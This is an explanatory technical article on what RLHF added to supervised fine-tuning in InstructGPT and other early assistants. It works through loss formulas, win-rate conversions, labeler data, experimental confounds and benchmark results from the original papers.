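# What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning in InstructGPT, Llama 2 and other early assistants

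## How supervised and RLHF models are made and compared

A pretrained language model continues text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to turn it into an assistant that answers requests. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, while RLHF trains it to write answers that score well under a second model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the early assistant papers, human judges preferred the outputs of models trained with SFT and then RLHF to those of models trained with SFT alone. It is harder to tell how much of that difference came from RLHF itself, because the two models usually differ in several other ways.

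RLHF began outside language. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly picked the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers fitted a reward function to those choices. OpenAI then applied the idea to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used much the same method to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, on a wide range of requests, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In *Lecture 1* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert describes InstructGPT's three-stage recipe as the standard approach for a few years afterwards.

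### One prompt through three stages

Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of what customers asked.

In the first stage a labeler, a person paid to write or judge answers, writes out five ideas. This answer is a demonstration. SFT then adjusts the pretrained model so that the labeler's answer becomes more probable, token by token. For one demonstration the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

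$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\phi) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\phi(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the labeler's answer, $y^*_t$ its $t$-th token and $y^*_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to that token.

Stiennon and colleagues list reasons why imitation falls short. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

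The second stage collects judgments. The SFT model writes several answers to the career prompt (between four and nine in InstructGPT) and a labeler ranks them. Suppose it writes four. Answer A lists five concrete ideas, B lists five that all come to the same thing, C stops after three, and D ignores the request and writes more prompts. A labeler who ranks them in that order has supplied six comparisons, since four answers form six pairs; nine answers form 36. The reward model, itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, trains on these pairs. For each pair the loss is

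$$L_{\mathrm{RM}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so $\sigma$ of the score gap is the reward model's estimate of how likely a labeler is to prefer $y_w$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. If the labeler preferred A, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the estimated chance that a labeler picks A is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

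This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its result. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations average 0.

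In the third stage the labelers have no part. The model writes an answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits how far any single update can move the model. It seeks to maximize

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

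The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ and the answers $y$ that the model in training writes. $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives to the whole answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, and in InstructGPT it was 0.02.

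Suppose the model produces a new answer to the career prompt that scores 1.5 and is fifty tokens long, with each token 1.5 times as probable as under the starting model. The penalty is 0.02 × 50 × ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which leaves 1.09. Answer A scores 1.2 and has no penalty if its probability has not changed, so it is worth more.

Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because the scores mean little for other kinds. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, $\beta$, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The training objective for their main models, PPO-ptx, also includes a term that rewards continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well, because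 plain PPO had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

### Other ways to use the same reward model

PPO is the most complicated method in common use for improving a model's answers with reward model scores. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is simpler. The model generates, say, ten answers to the career prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one with the ordinary SFT loss, as though a labeler had written it. Lambert lists Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, among the models whose training includes this stage.

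Best-of-n draws $n$ answers from the model for each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, with no further training of the model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (DeepMind, 2022) describes using reward models both to train Sparrow with RL and to re-rank its answers at the time of use. Best-of-n moves the extra computation from training to use, since every reply takes $n$ draws.

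Best-of-n sampling lets an SFT-only model benefit from human comparisons without any reinforcement learning. If a reward model picks the best of $n$ answers and that answer is compared with one fresh answer from the same model, all $n+1$ answers are equally likely to have the highest score. The best-of-n answer therefore scores higher $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n = 4$. Labelers would prefer it less often than that, because the reward model only approximates their preferences.

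### Win rates and reward gaps

Papers mostly report these comparisons as win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. The pairwise model that underlies the reward loss also links win rate to reward. If model 1's answers score $\Delta$ higher than model 2's, model 1 wins with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, and turning the formula round gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

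A 73% win rate, about what labelers gave InstructGPT against its SFT baseline, therefore corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.4, and 95% to a gap of 2.9. One unit of reward equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, plots the company's models on an Elo scale with the matching win rates beside it.

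Unlike win rates, gaps can be added and subtracted. If one model beats human-written answers 60% of the time and another beats them 40% of the time, their gaps from the human writers are +0.41 and −0.41, so the first should beat the second about 69% of the time. This helps when two papers use different opponents. Stiennon and colleagues compared every model with the human-written summaries in their dataset, while Ouyang and colleagues compared theirs with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, so a 60% win rate in one paper can't be compared directly with 60% in the other.

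The conversion is an approximation, and it can fail in at least three ways:

- A win rate averages over prompts. Suppose two models are equal on half the prompts and one leads by 3 on the other half. Its win rate is about 73%, which converts to a gap of 1.0, but the true average gap is 1.5.
- Average reward and win rate can rank two models differently. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) builds an example from three answers with scores 0, ln 2 and ln 9. With those scores, a model that gives the best answer a third of the time and the worst otherwise has a higher average reward (0.73) than one that always gives the middle answer (0.69), yet it loses to it 50.5% of the time.
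- Ties need a rule. If a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30%, its win rate is 40%, 55% or 57%, depending on whether the paper counts ties as losses, as half-wins or not at all.

The first and third matter most in practice. The disagreement in the Nash example is real but tiny.

### What else can differ

In a controlled comparison, an SFT-only model and its RLHF successor would differ only in the use of RLHF. In practice they can differ in many other ways, and any other difference that might explain the gap between them is a confound. InstructGPT shows most of these confounds, mainly because Ouyang and colleagues documented its training in such detail.

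| | SFT-only baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Demonstrations for 12,725 prompts | The same demonstrations, plus rankings for 33,207 prompts |
| Source of prompts | 89% labelers, 11% customers | For the PPO stage, 31,144 prompts, all from customers |
| Compute (175B model) | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days |
| Supervised training | 16 passes through the demonstrations | 2 passes, with 10% pretraining data in the mix |
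| Choice of final model | Highest reward model score | Highest labeler ratings |

The serious differences between the SFT and RLHF models are in the human data and the prompts. InstructGPT also used labelers' judgments on additional prompts, more than twice as many as the SFT baseline had demonstrations for. Most of these new prompts came from customers, as did the prompts in the main test. The SFT prompts had a median length of 283 tokens, against 62 for the PPO prompts and 49 for the test set, partly because labelers wrote many of them as an instruction with several worked examples. The researchers also made several training items from one such instruction by swapping the examples, so the total of 12,725 SFT training items overstates their variety. An SFT model trained on short customer requests might have closed some of the gap, but the headline comparison can't show how much.

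The twelvefold difference in compute matters less than it appears to. Ouyang and colleagues searched over the number of training passes for their SFT models, so they could have trained longer on the same demonstrations, and presumably doing so didn't help. Extra compute would have needed extra data to be useful. The different starting point matters even less, because the team tried several starting models for PPO and found the results fairly insensitive to the choice. However, the published SFT baseline is not the model PPO started from, so the gap between them is not strictly a before-and-after measurement.

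Model selection can bias a result in either direction. Choosing the final PPO models by labelers' ratings favors candidates that suit those labelers' tastes or got lucky in the ratings. The SFT baseline was selected in a similar way, using reward model scores, so the advantage to InstructGPT is probably modest.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and a model can look worse in a comparison merely because its temperature is set too high. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model in their final human evaluations, after finding that it worked better than higher settings. Ouyang and colleagues print sample answers from InstructGPT at temperature 1 and from GPT-3 at 0.7, and note that this slightly disadvantages InstructGPT.

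Comparisons also differ in their judge, which can be paid labelers, another language model or the team's own reward model. The reward model is the least trustworthy of these, since RLHF trains a model to raise that reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their preference comparisons in half, fitting a separate reward model to each half, training against one and checking the scores with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the one held back.

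Human ratings depend on the instructions given to the raters. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The supervised and RLHF models were both trained on labels made under the earlier instructions, so the change does not necessarily favour either, though the RLHF model was trained on far more of those labels.

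Not every early paper has an SFT-only model to compare with. Bai and colleagues skipped the demonstration stage and started from a model trained to behave as though a fixed prompt preceded its input, a step they call context distillation and liken to simple prompting. Their gains from RLHF are relative to that model, and a good SFT model would have been a stronger baseline.

### Three questions inside "RLHF beat SFT"

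The easiest question to test is whether adding RLHF to an SFT model improves it. The RLHF model is trained from the SFT model and then compared with it, so the result includes the effect of everything RLHF adds, including the extra labels. Stiennon and colleagues' design comes close to this, because their supervised model was the baseline, the starting point for PPO and the reference for the KL penalty. This comparison may be all a company needs if it already has an SFT model and a budget for labels.

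Testing whether comparisons help more than demonstrations requires giving the SFT model enough new demonstrations, on the same sort of prompts, to match the labeler time that went into the rankings. The case for comparisons is that judging is easier than writing, which is plausible for poems but less obvious for InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues make this case for qualities such as tone or creativity, where no single answer is the correct one to imitate, and Lambert argues that anyone can tell which of two poems is better while few can write a masterpiece. But half of InstructGPT's demonstrations for labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, while a ranking meant reading four to nine answers, rating each from 1 to 7 and filling in a list of yes-or-no labels. A labeler may well have written some of those demonstrations faster than they could have ranked the alternatives.

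The last question is whether reinforcement learning improves a model more than other methods that use the same preference comparisons. Answering it requires testing PPO against best-of-n and rejection sampling fine-tuning with the same reward model. It also requires testing PPO against direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A paper can show a large gain from its RLHF stage without answering this question, since almost all of the gain might come from the comparisons. Lambert thinks PPO, DPO and rejection sampling all have the same underlying objective and that reinforcement learning generally gives the best final performance, though he calls the evidence mixed. He estimates that DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance with far less work.

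## Labeler comparisons in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by asking contractors which model's answers they preferred. In the comparison most relevant to SFT, labelers chose InstructGPT over an SFT-only model of the same size 73.4% of the time. That is a large lead, but it is unclear how much of it came from reinforcement learning and how much from InstructGPT's extra human data.

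### How the labelers judged the models

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The same team wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and carried out the main evaluations. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. The people who judged InstructGPT therefore already tended to rank answers the way the researchers did.

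Customers of OpenAI's API typed the test prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, so the test set doesn't include prompts sent by finished products built on the API. The researchers split the data by customer, so no customer contributed to both the training data and the 3,196 test prompts.

The customers wrote these prompts for an earlier InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues note that this probably puts plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because people phrase requests differently for a model that only continues text. They therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The main test does not disadvantage the SFT baseline and may even favor it, because the customers were writing for a similar model.

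Labelers rated and ranked the answers as they had for the reward model's training data. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B). For each model, they calculated how often labelers preferred its answers to those of the 175B SFT model, which they chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group.

Labelers disagreed a good deal. Two members of the training team agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, which limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose each labeler gives the team's majority preference with probability $q$ and the opposite otherwise. Two labelers then agree with probability

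$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.726 when $q$ is about 0.84. On this simple model, a system that the majority preferred on every single prompt would still win only 84% of comparisons, and a 73.4% win rate would mean that the majority preferred InstructGPT on about 85% of prompts. Labelers surely disagree less when one answer is obviously bad, so this is only a rough guide.

### Which opponent each number refers to

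Ouyang and colleagues report win rates for the 175B InstructGPT against five opponents, all of them also 175B models.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT-only model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The few-shot prefix is text placed before the customer's prompt to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing tasks with written instructions.

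People usually quote the 85% and 71% figures, but neither involves the SFT model. The 73.4% comes from a parenthesis in a passage about FLAN and T0, where the researchers call it a win rate against "our baseline". This fairly clearly means the 175B SFT model, since the same sentence has just mentioned "our SFT baseline" and that model is the baseline in their charts. Ouyang and colleagues left out the 73.4% when they published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but kept the 85% and the 71%.

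The other win rates in the same parenthesis are consistent with "our baseline" being the SFT model. The T0 model wins 26.8% of comparisons against the baseline, and the FLAN model wins 29.8%. On this reading, converting the win rates to reward gaps puts InstructGPT 1.0 above the SFT model and the SFT model 1.0 above T0. Adding these gaps predicts that InstructGPT should beat T0 88% of the time, and the same method predicts 87% for FLAN. The measured rates were 79% and 78%. Correcting each win rate for labeler disagreement, using the 84% figure above, lowers both predictions to 81%, which is within the error margins.

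InstructGPT's 71% win rate against few-shot GPT-3 is lower than expected. Ouyang and colleagues rank few-shot GPT-3 below the SFT model, so InstructGPT should beat it more often than the 73.4% it achieved against the SFT model. The error margins overlap, and their widths suggest that the few-shot comparison rests on around 500 judgments and the SFT comparison on nearly 2,000, so noise may fully explain the discrepancy. Another possibility is that an hour's work on a prompt brought GPT-3 closer to the SFT model than the ranking suggests, which would mean the SFT baseline was not very strong.

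### The 1.3B model that beat GPT-3

The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. This shows the effect of fine-tuning on human data, but not what RLHF added to SFT, because GPT-3 had received neither.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe: "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes." The labeler's demonstration was a one-line list of ingredients. InstructGPT wrote the same baking instruction and then a list. A model of any size that had learned nothing from the demonstrations except to attempt the task would have a good chance of beating GPT-3 on a prompt like this. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to fine-tuning on their human data, which includes the demonstrations. Comparing the 1.3B InstructGPT with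 the 1.3B SFT model would show what RLHF added at that size.

The public accounts gave this result more prominence than the SFT comparison. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), puts the 1.3B result near the top. It also suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That explanation would apply to SFT at least as well, since the 175B SFT model used about 0.13% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. In an interview with Scale (2022), which supplied some of the labelers, first author Long Ouyang said the team still used supervised learning, though not as its main tool.

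### Results across sizes, prompts and labelers

Ouyang and colleagues give exact win rates only for the 175B models, but they report that labelers preferred InstructGPT at all three sizes. GPT-3 did worst, the few-shot prefix helped, SFT on demonstrations helped more, and adding PPO to SFT did best. A single 6B reward model scored answers for every size of InstructGPT, so it was more than four times larger than the smallest model it trained (1.3B) and about 29 times smaller than the largest (175B).

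Mixing pretraining updates into PPO (PPO-ptx) made little difference to labelers' preferences, so PPO's lead over SFT does not depend on it. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, except that PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger model sizes.

The researchers also hired a second set of labelers, from the same two vendors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This was a sensible precaution because the reward model learned the tastes of about 40 people who then judged PPO's answers, so InstructGPT could have scored well by matching those particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the held-out labelers favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The held-out labelers also agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%). In a separate test, reward models were only slightly less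 accurate at predicting the choices of labelers outside their training data.

The held-out group's ratings make it unlikely that InstructGPT won by fitting the quirks of particular individuals. They are weaker evidence that it didn't win by fitting tastes that paid contractors tend to share, since both groups came from the same vendors and did the same kind of work. Ouyang and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and call for work with broader groups of users.

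### What InstructGPT learned from that the SFT model did not

This table breaks down the human data behind the two models by stage and by who wrote the prompts.

| Stage | Labeler-written prompts | Customer prompts | What labelers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |
| Main test | 0 | 3,196 | Ratings and a ranking |

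The 33,207 rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, at 6 to 36 pairs each, but these totals overstate the information in them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because pairs from one ranking share the same answers. They fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit. The number of prompts is a better guide to how much more human data InstructGPT had.

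The difference is larger for customer prompts, of which the reward model's training data had about 19 times as many as the SFT data. Dividing the number of customer prompts by the average per customer gives roughly 870 customers for the demonstrations and 5,000 for the rankings. Tasks whose answer had to come from text supplied in the prompt, such as summarization, made up 27% of the SFT training prompts, 19% of the reward model's training prompts and 12% of the test set.

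All of this favors InstructGPT, whose extra data was about the kind of request that made up the test.

It is hard to say how much the SFT model would have gained from the same exposure, but the FLAN and T0 models show that the choice of supervised data can matter a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, trying several training settings and keeping the version with the highest reward model score. Both chosen versions had seen 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of demonstrations. Labelers still preferred the SFT model to FLAN about 70% of the time and to T0 about 73% of the time (the complements of the figures above). Ouyang and colleagues call the two models "slightly worse" than the SFT baseline, which seems too mild. The SFT model's reward score was 0.9 and 1.0 higher than theirs, and InstructGPT's was 1.0 higher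 than the SFT model's. By this measure, replacing academic tasks with labelers' demonstrations improved a supervised model about as much as the whole RLHF stage improved the SFT baseline.

A shortage of training data doesn't explain FLAN's weak results, since its reward model score stopped rising after the first 400,000 examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute them to public datasets favoring tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They add that it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of real users' requests.

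The comparison with FLAN and T0 is indirect evidence about InstructGPT's own prompts. Prompts in FLAN and T0 are much further from the test set than the labelers' prompts are, and their answers differ too, so moving from labeler prompts to customer prompts would probably bring a smaller improvement. But the comparison does show that the source of the data matters.

### Starting model, compute, selection and instructions

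The other differences are less worrying, and several of them count against InstructGPT.

PPO started from an SFT model trained for only two passes through the demonstrations. This was not the published SFT baseline, although the main text gives the impression that it was. Ouyang and colleagues found that longer training improved SFT models' ratings, so the starting model was probably weaker than the baseline. If so, PPO improved its starting model by more than the 73.4% suggests. The stronger SFT model is still the right comparison for someone deciding whether to do RLHF at all.

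InstructGPT took about twelve times as much compute to train as the SFT model, and much of the extra went to pretraining examples, which had little effect on labelers' preferences. PPO-ptx processes eight of these examples for every answer the model writes, which doubled the training time, according to the InstructGPT paper. Without them, the ratio would be closer to six to one. SFT and PPO used similar numbers of task examples. SFT made 16 passes over 12,725 demonstrations, for a total of about 204,000, and PPO used 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

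The SFT model doesn't seem to have lacked training compute either. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass through the training set, a sign of memorization, although labelers' ratings of its outputs kept improving for longer.

Model selection gave both InstructGPT and the SFT baseline a small advantage. The researchers chose the final PPO models by labelers' ratings, and at 175B they had tried just two learning rates (the setting for how far each update moves the model). When two candidates are equally good, the one with the higher measured rating will look better than it is by about 0.56 standard errors on average. If those ratings were about as noisy as the 73.4% figure, which has a standard error of roughly one point, this adds about half a point to InstructGPT's win rate, or nothing if the team used separate prompts for selection. They tested five learning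 rates for the 175B SFT model and selected it by reward model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than the loss on held-out demonstrations. The "SFT-only" baseline therefore also benefited from human comparisons, through the choice of its training settings.

The change in labelers' instructions is harder to assess. The final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but labelers could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, like medical or legal advice. Under these rules InstructGPT should lose points for answers like the list of tips it gave in reply to a question about shoplifting, though the SFT model may have answered the same way.

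The new instructions probably hurt InstructGPT slightly more than the SFT model. Chart values in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* show that labelers flagged invented facts in the SFT model's answers less than half as often as in InstructGPT's. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, and InstructGPT might have had a bigger lead if the test had kept the training instructions.

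### Losses on public benchmarks

Plain PPO also made the model worse at several standard language tasks, a drop Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They mostly compare their models with GPT-3, but their full results also include the SFT model. These are the 175B models' scores with worked examples in the prompt (higher is better).

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
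| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures overlap between a translation and a human reference. Plain PPO scored 14 points below the SFT model on SQuADv2 and 8 or 9 points below on DROP and translation. A team that cared about these tasks might well have preferred the SFT model, even though labelers did not. Adding the pretraining updates recovered most of the loss. PPO-ptx beat the SFT model on three of the four benchmarks and trailed on DROP.

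Some of the decline in benchmark scores came from supervised training. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2, so almost all of the decline was already present in the SFT model.

The comparison between SFT and PPO-ptx is not quite fair here, because the SFT baseline was fine-tuned without pretraining data mixed in. With that data, it would probably have kept more of GPT-3's abilities as well. In a test on the 1.3B model, a stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining updates. Even at 100 times its normal weight, the penalty failed to recover the lost scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it badly reduced the reward.

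### The control that was missing

The most useful experiment for interpreting the 73.4% would be to train an SFT model on enough extra demonstrations for customer prompts to match the labeler time spent on the rankings. Outsiders can't work out from the published record how many that would be. In the checklist that accompanies their conference paper, Ouyang and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether they disclosed labelers' wages and the total amount spent on them.

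The researchers could also have fine-tuned the SFT model on the top-ranked answer from each of the 33,207 rankings, using the ordinary supervised loss. This would have given it the same customer prompts and some of the same human judgments without new labels, a reward model or PPO. Each winner was the best of four to nine answers, mostly written by supervised models. By the same arithmetic as for best-of-n, the winners would beat a fresh answer from the same model 80% to 90% of the time if labelers judged consistently. Real labelers are noisier, and a model that imitates the winners won't match them every time. Even so, the winners should have been ahead of typical SFT answers by something like the margin that InstructGPT achieved, which makes fine-tuning on them a serious alternative to PPO. Ouyang and colleagues list this kind of method among their open questions, as simpler imitation on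 "a subset of the comparison data". They also suggest that comparisons may not be the most efficient form of feedback, and that labelers could edit the model's answers instead.

Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model would have isolated PPO more directly. Without any of these tests, the InstructGPT evaluation shows that the full RLHF pipeline beat its supervised part on OpenAI's customer prompts. It can't show how much the comparisons, the prompts and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

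Later studies have run experiments closer to these controls on other models. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares SFT with preference-based training under a fixed data budget, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *RLSR* (2025) uses one supervised dataset both for imitation and to derive a reward for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines how to divide an annotation budget between SFT and RL.

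## Summarization, Anthropic's assistant, WebGPT and Sparrow

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind ran four other human-rated comparisons between 2020 and 2022, some with controls that InstructGPT lacked. Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser in *WebGPT*. Bai and colleagues built Anthropic's general chat assistant. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* introduced DeepMind's Sparrow, a chat agent that can search Google and cite what it finds.

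Anthropic had no supervised model, and the other three teams used the term differently, so the same win rate can mean different things in different papers.

| | What the supervised model imitated | Human judgments behind the reward model | Main opponent in human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users' own summaries of about 117,000 posts | About 65,000 comparisons | The Reddit users' summaries |
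| Nakano and colleagues | About 6,200 browsing sessions by labelers | About 16,000 comparisons | The supervised model, and the labelers' answers |
| Bai and colleagues | Nothing written by labelers | About 140,000 comparisons, then 22,000 more | A model that behaves as if prompted |
| Sparrow | Model replies that raters had picked as best | Choices among candidate replies, and ratings of rule-breaking | Two prompted models |

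### Models against human writers

Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a model's summary next to the one a Reddit user had written for their own post, and asked which was better. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3B model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Converting both rates to reward gaps gives the small RLHF model a lead of 0.73, so it should beat the large supervised model about 67% of the time. Labelers preferred the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 70% of the time.

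The supervised models seem to have learned most of what they could from their examples. Labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave full marks to 23% of the Reddit users' summaries, 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's, and 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's.

The Reddit users also had a different aim from the labelers. People add a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) for readers who have the full post in front of them, but OpenAI's labelers judged how well a summary served someone who couldn't see the post. Supervised training moved the model toward the Reddit users' habits, while RLHF moved it toward the standard the labelers later used to compare the two models' summaries. Demonstrations written by the labelers would have removed this difference. Stiennon and colleagues considered spending as much labeler time on demonstrations as they had on comparisons, which took thousands of hours, but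 decided it was prohibitively expensive.

The rest of their design is fairly clean. Most batches of comparisons included some between the supervised model's summaries and those by Reddit users, to check whether labelers' standards were drifting, and the researchers found little drift. PPO used about 273,000 posts, more than twice as many as supervised training, because it doesn't need a human summary for each post. The researchers also trained the supervised models at lower numerical precision by mistake, but they estimate that this hurt performance less than a 20% increase in model size would have helped it.

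WebGPT's human opponents make a better baseline, because Nakano and colleagues' labelers wrote their answers in the same browser as the model and to nearly the same criteria that the judges used. The best WebGPT model beat them 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as evidence that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them more than half the time, though they add that it might do so by being less erratic. Their own supervised model doesn't seem to have done so. The best model beat it 68% of the time, which implies that the supervised model would beat the labelers about 37% of the time.

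Bai and colleagues paid professional writers to play the assistant in sample conversations, and crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's final model to the writers about 57% of the time. The researchers warn that this may not hold for real tasks. In all three projects, a model trained with human feedback did better than human-written answers. In the two projects that had a supervised model, training by imitation seems to have produced answers worse than the human-written ones.

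### How much of the summarization lead was length

The RLHF summaries were longer than the Reddit users' summaries, and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues had planned for this. They kept only posts whose human summary had 24 to 48 tokens, so that the lengths of human and model summaries would overlap enough to compare. They then fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, with two kinds of input: which system wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols, it estimates

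$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma \ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the value labelers put on length. Setting the length ratio to 1 removes the last term and gives the win rate that the systems would have at equal length.

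Correcting for length lowered the RLHF models' win rates against the human summaries by about five points, to about 65% for the 6.7B model. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B RLHF and supervised models.

The two thirds that remain after correcting for length are the better estimate of what the human judgments added, because a team could get longer summaries from supervised training alone, without any comparisons, by keeping only the longer examples. But the correction also removes some real improvement in the summaries. The RLHF models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes, and a longer summary can cover more.

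The researchers also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles. These are the average quality ratings, from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

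RLHF on Reddit posts brought the model almost level with one trained on news summaries. The RLHF summaries were also 48 characters longer than those of the supervised Reddit model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that 100 more characters would raise the supervised model's score by 0.38 points and the RLHF model's by 0.87. At those rates, the extra length would explain between a fifth and a half of the RLHF model's 0.84-point lead.

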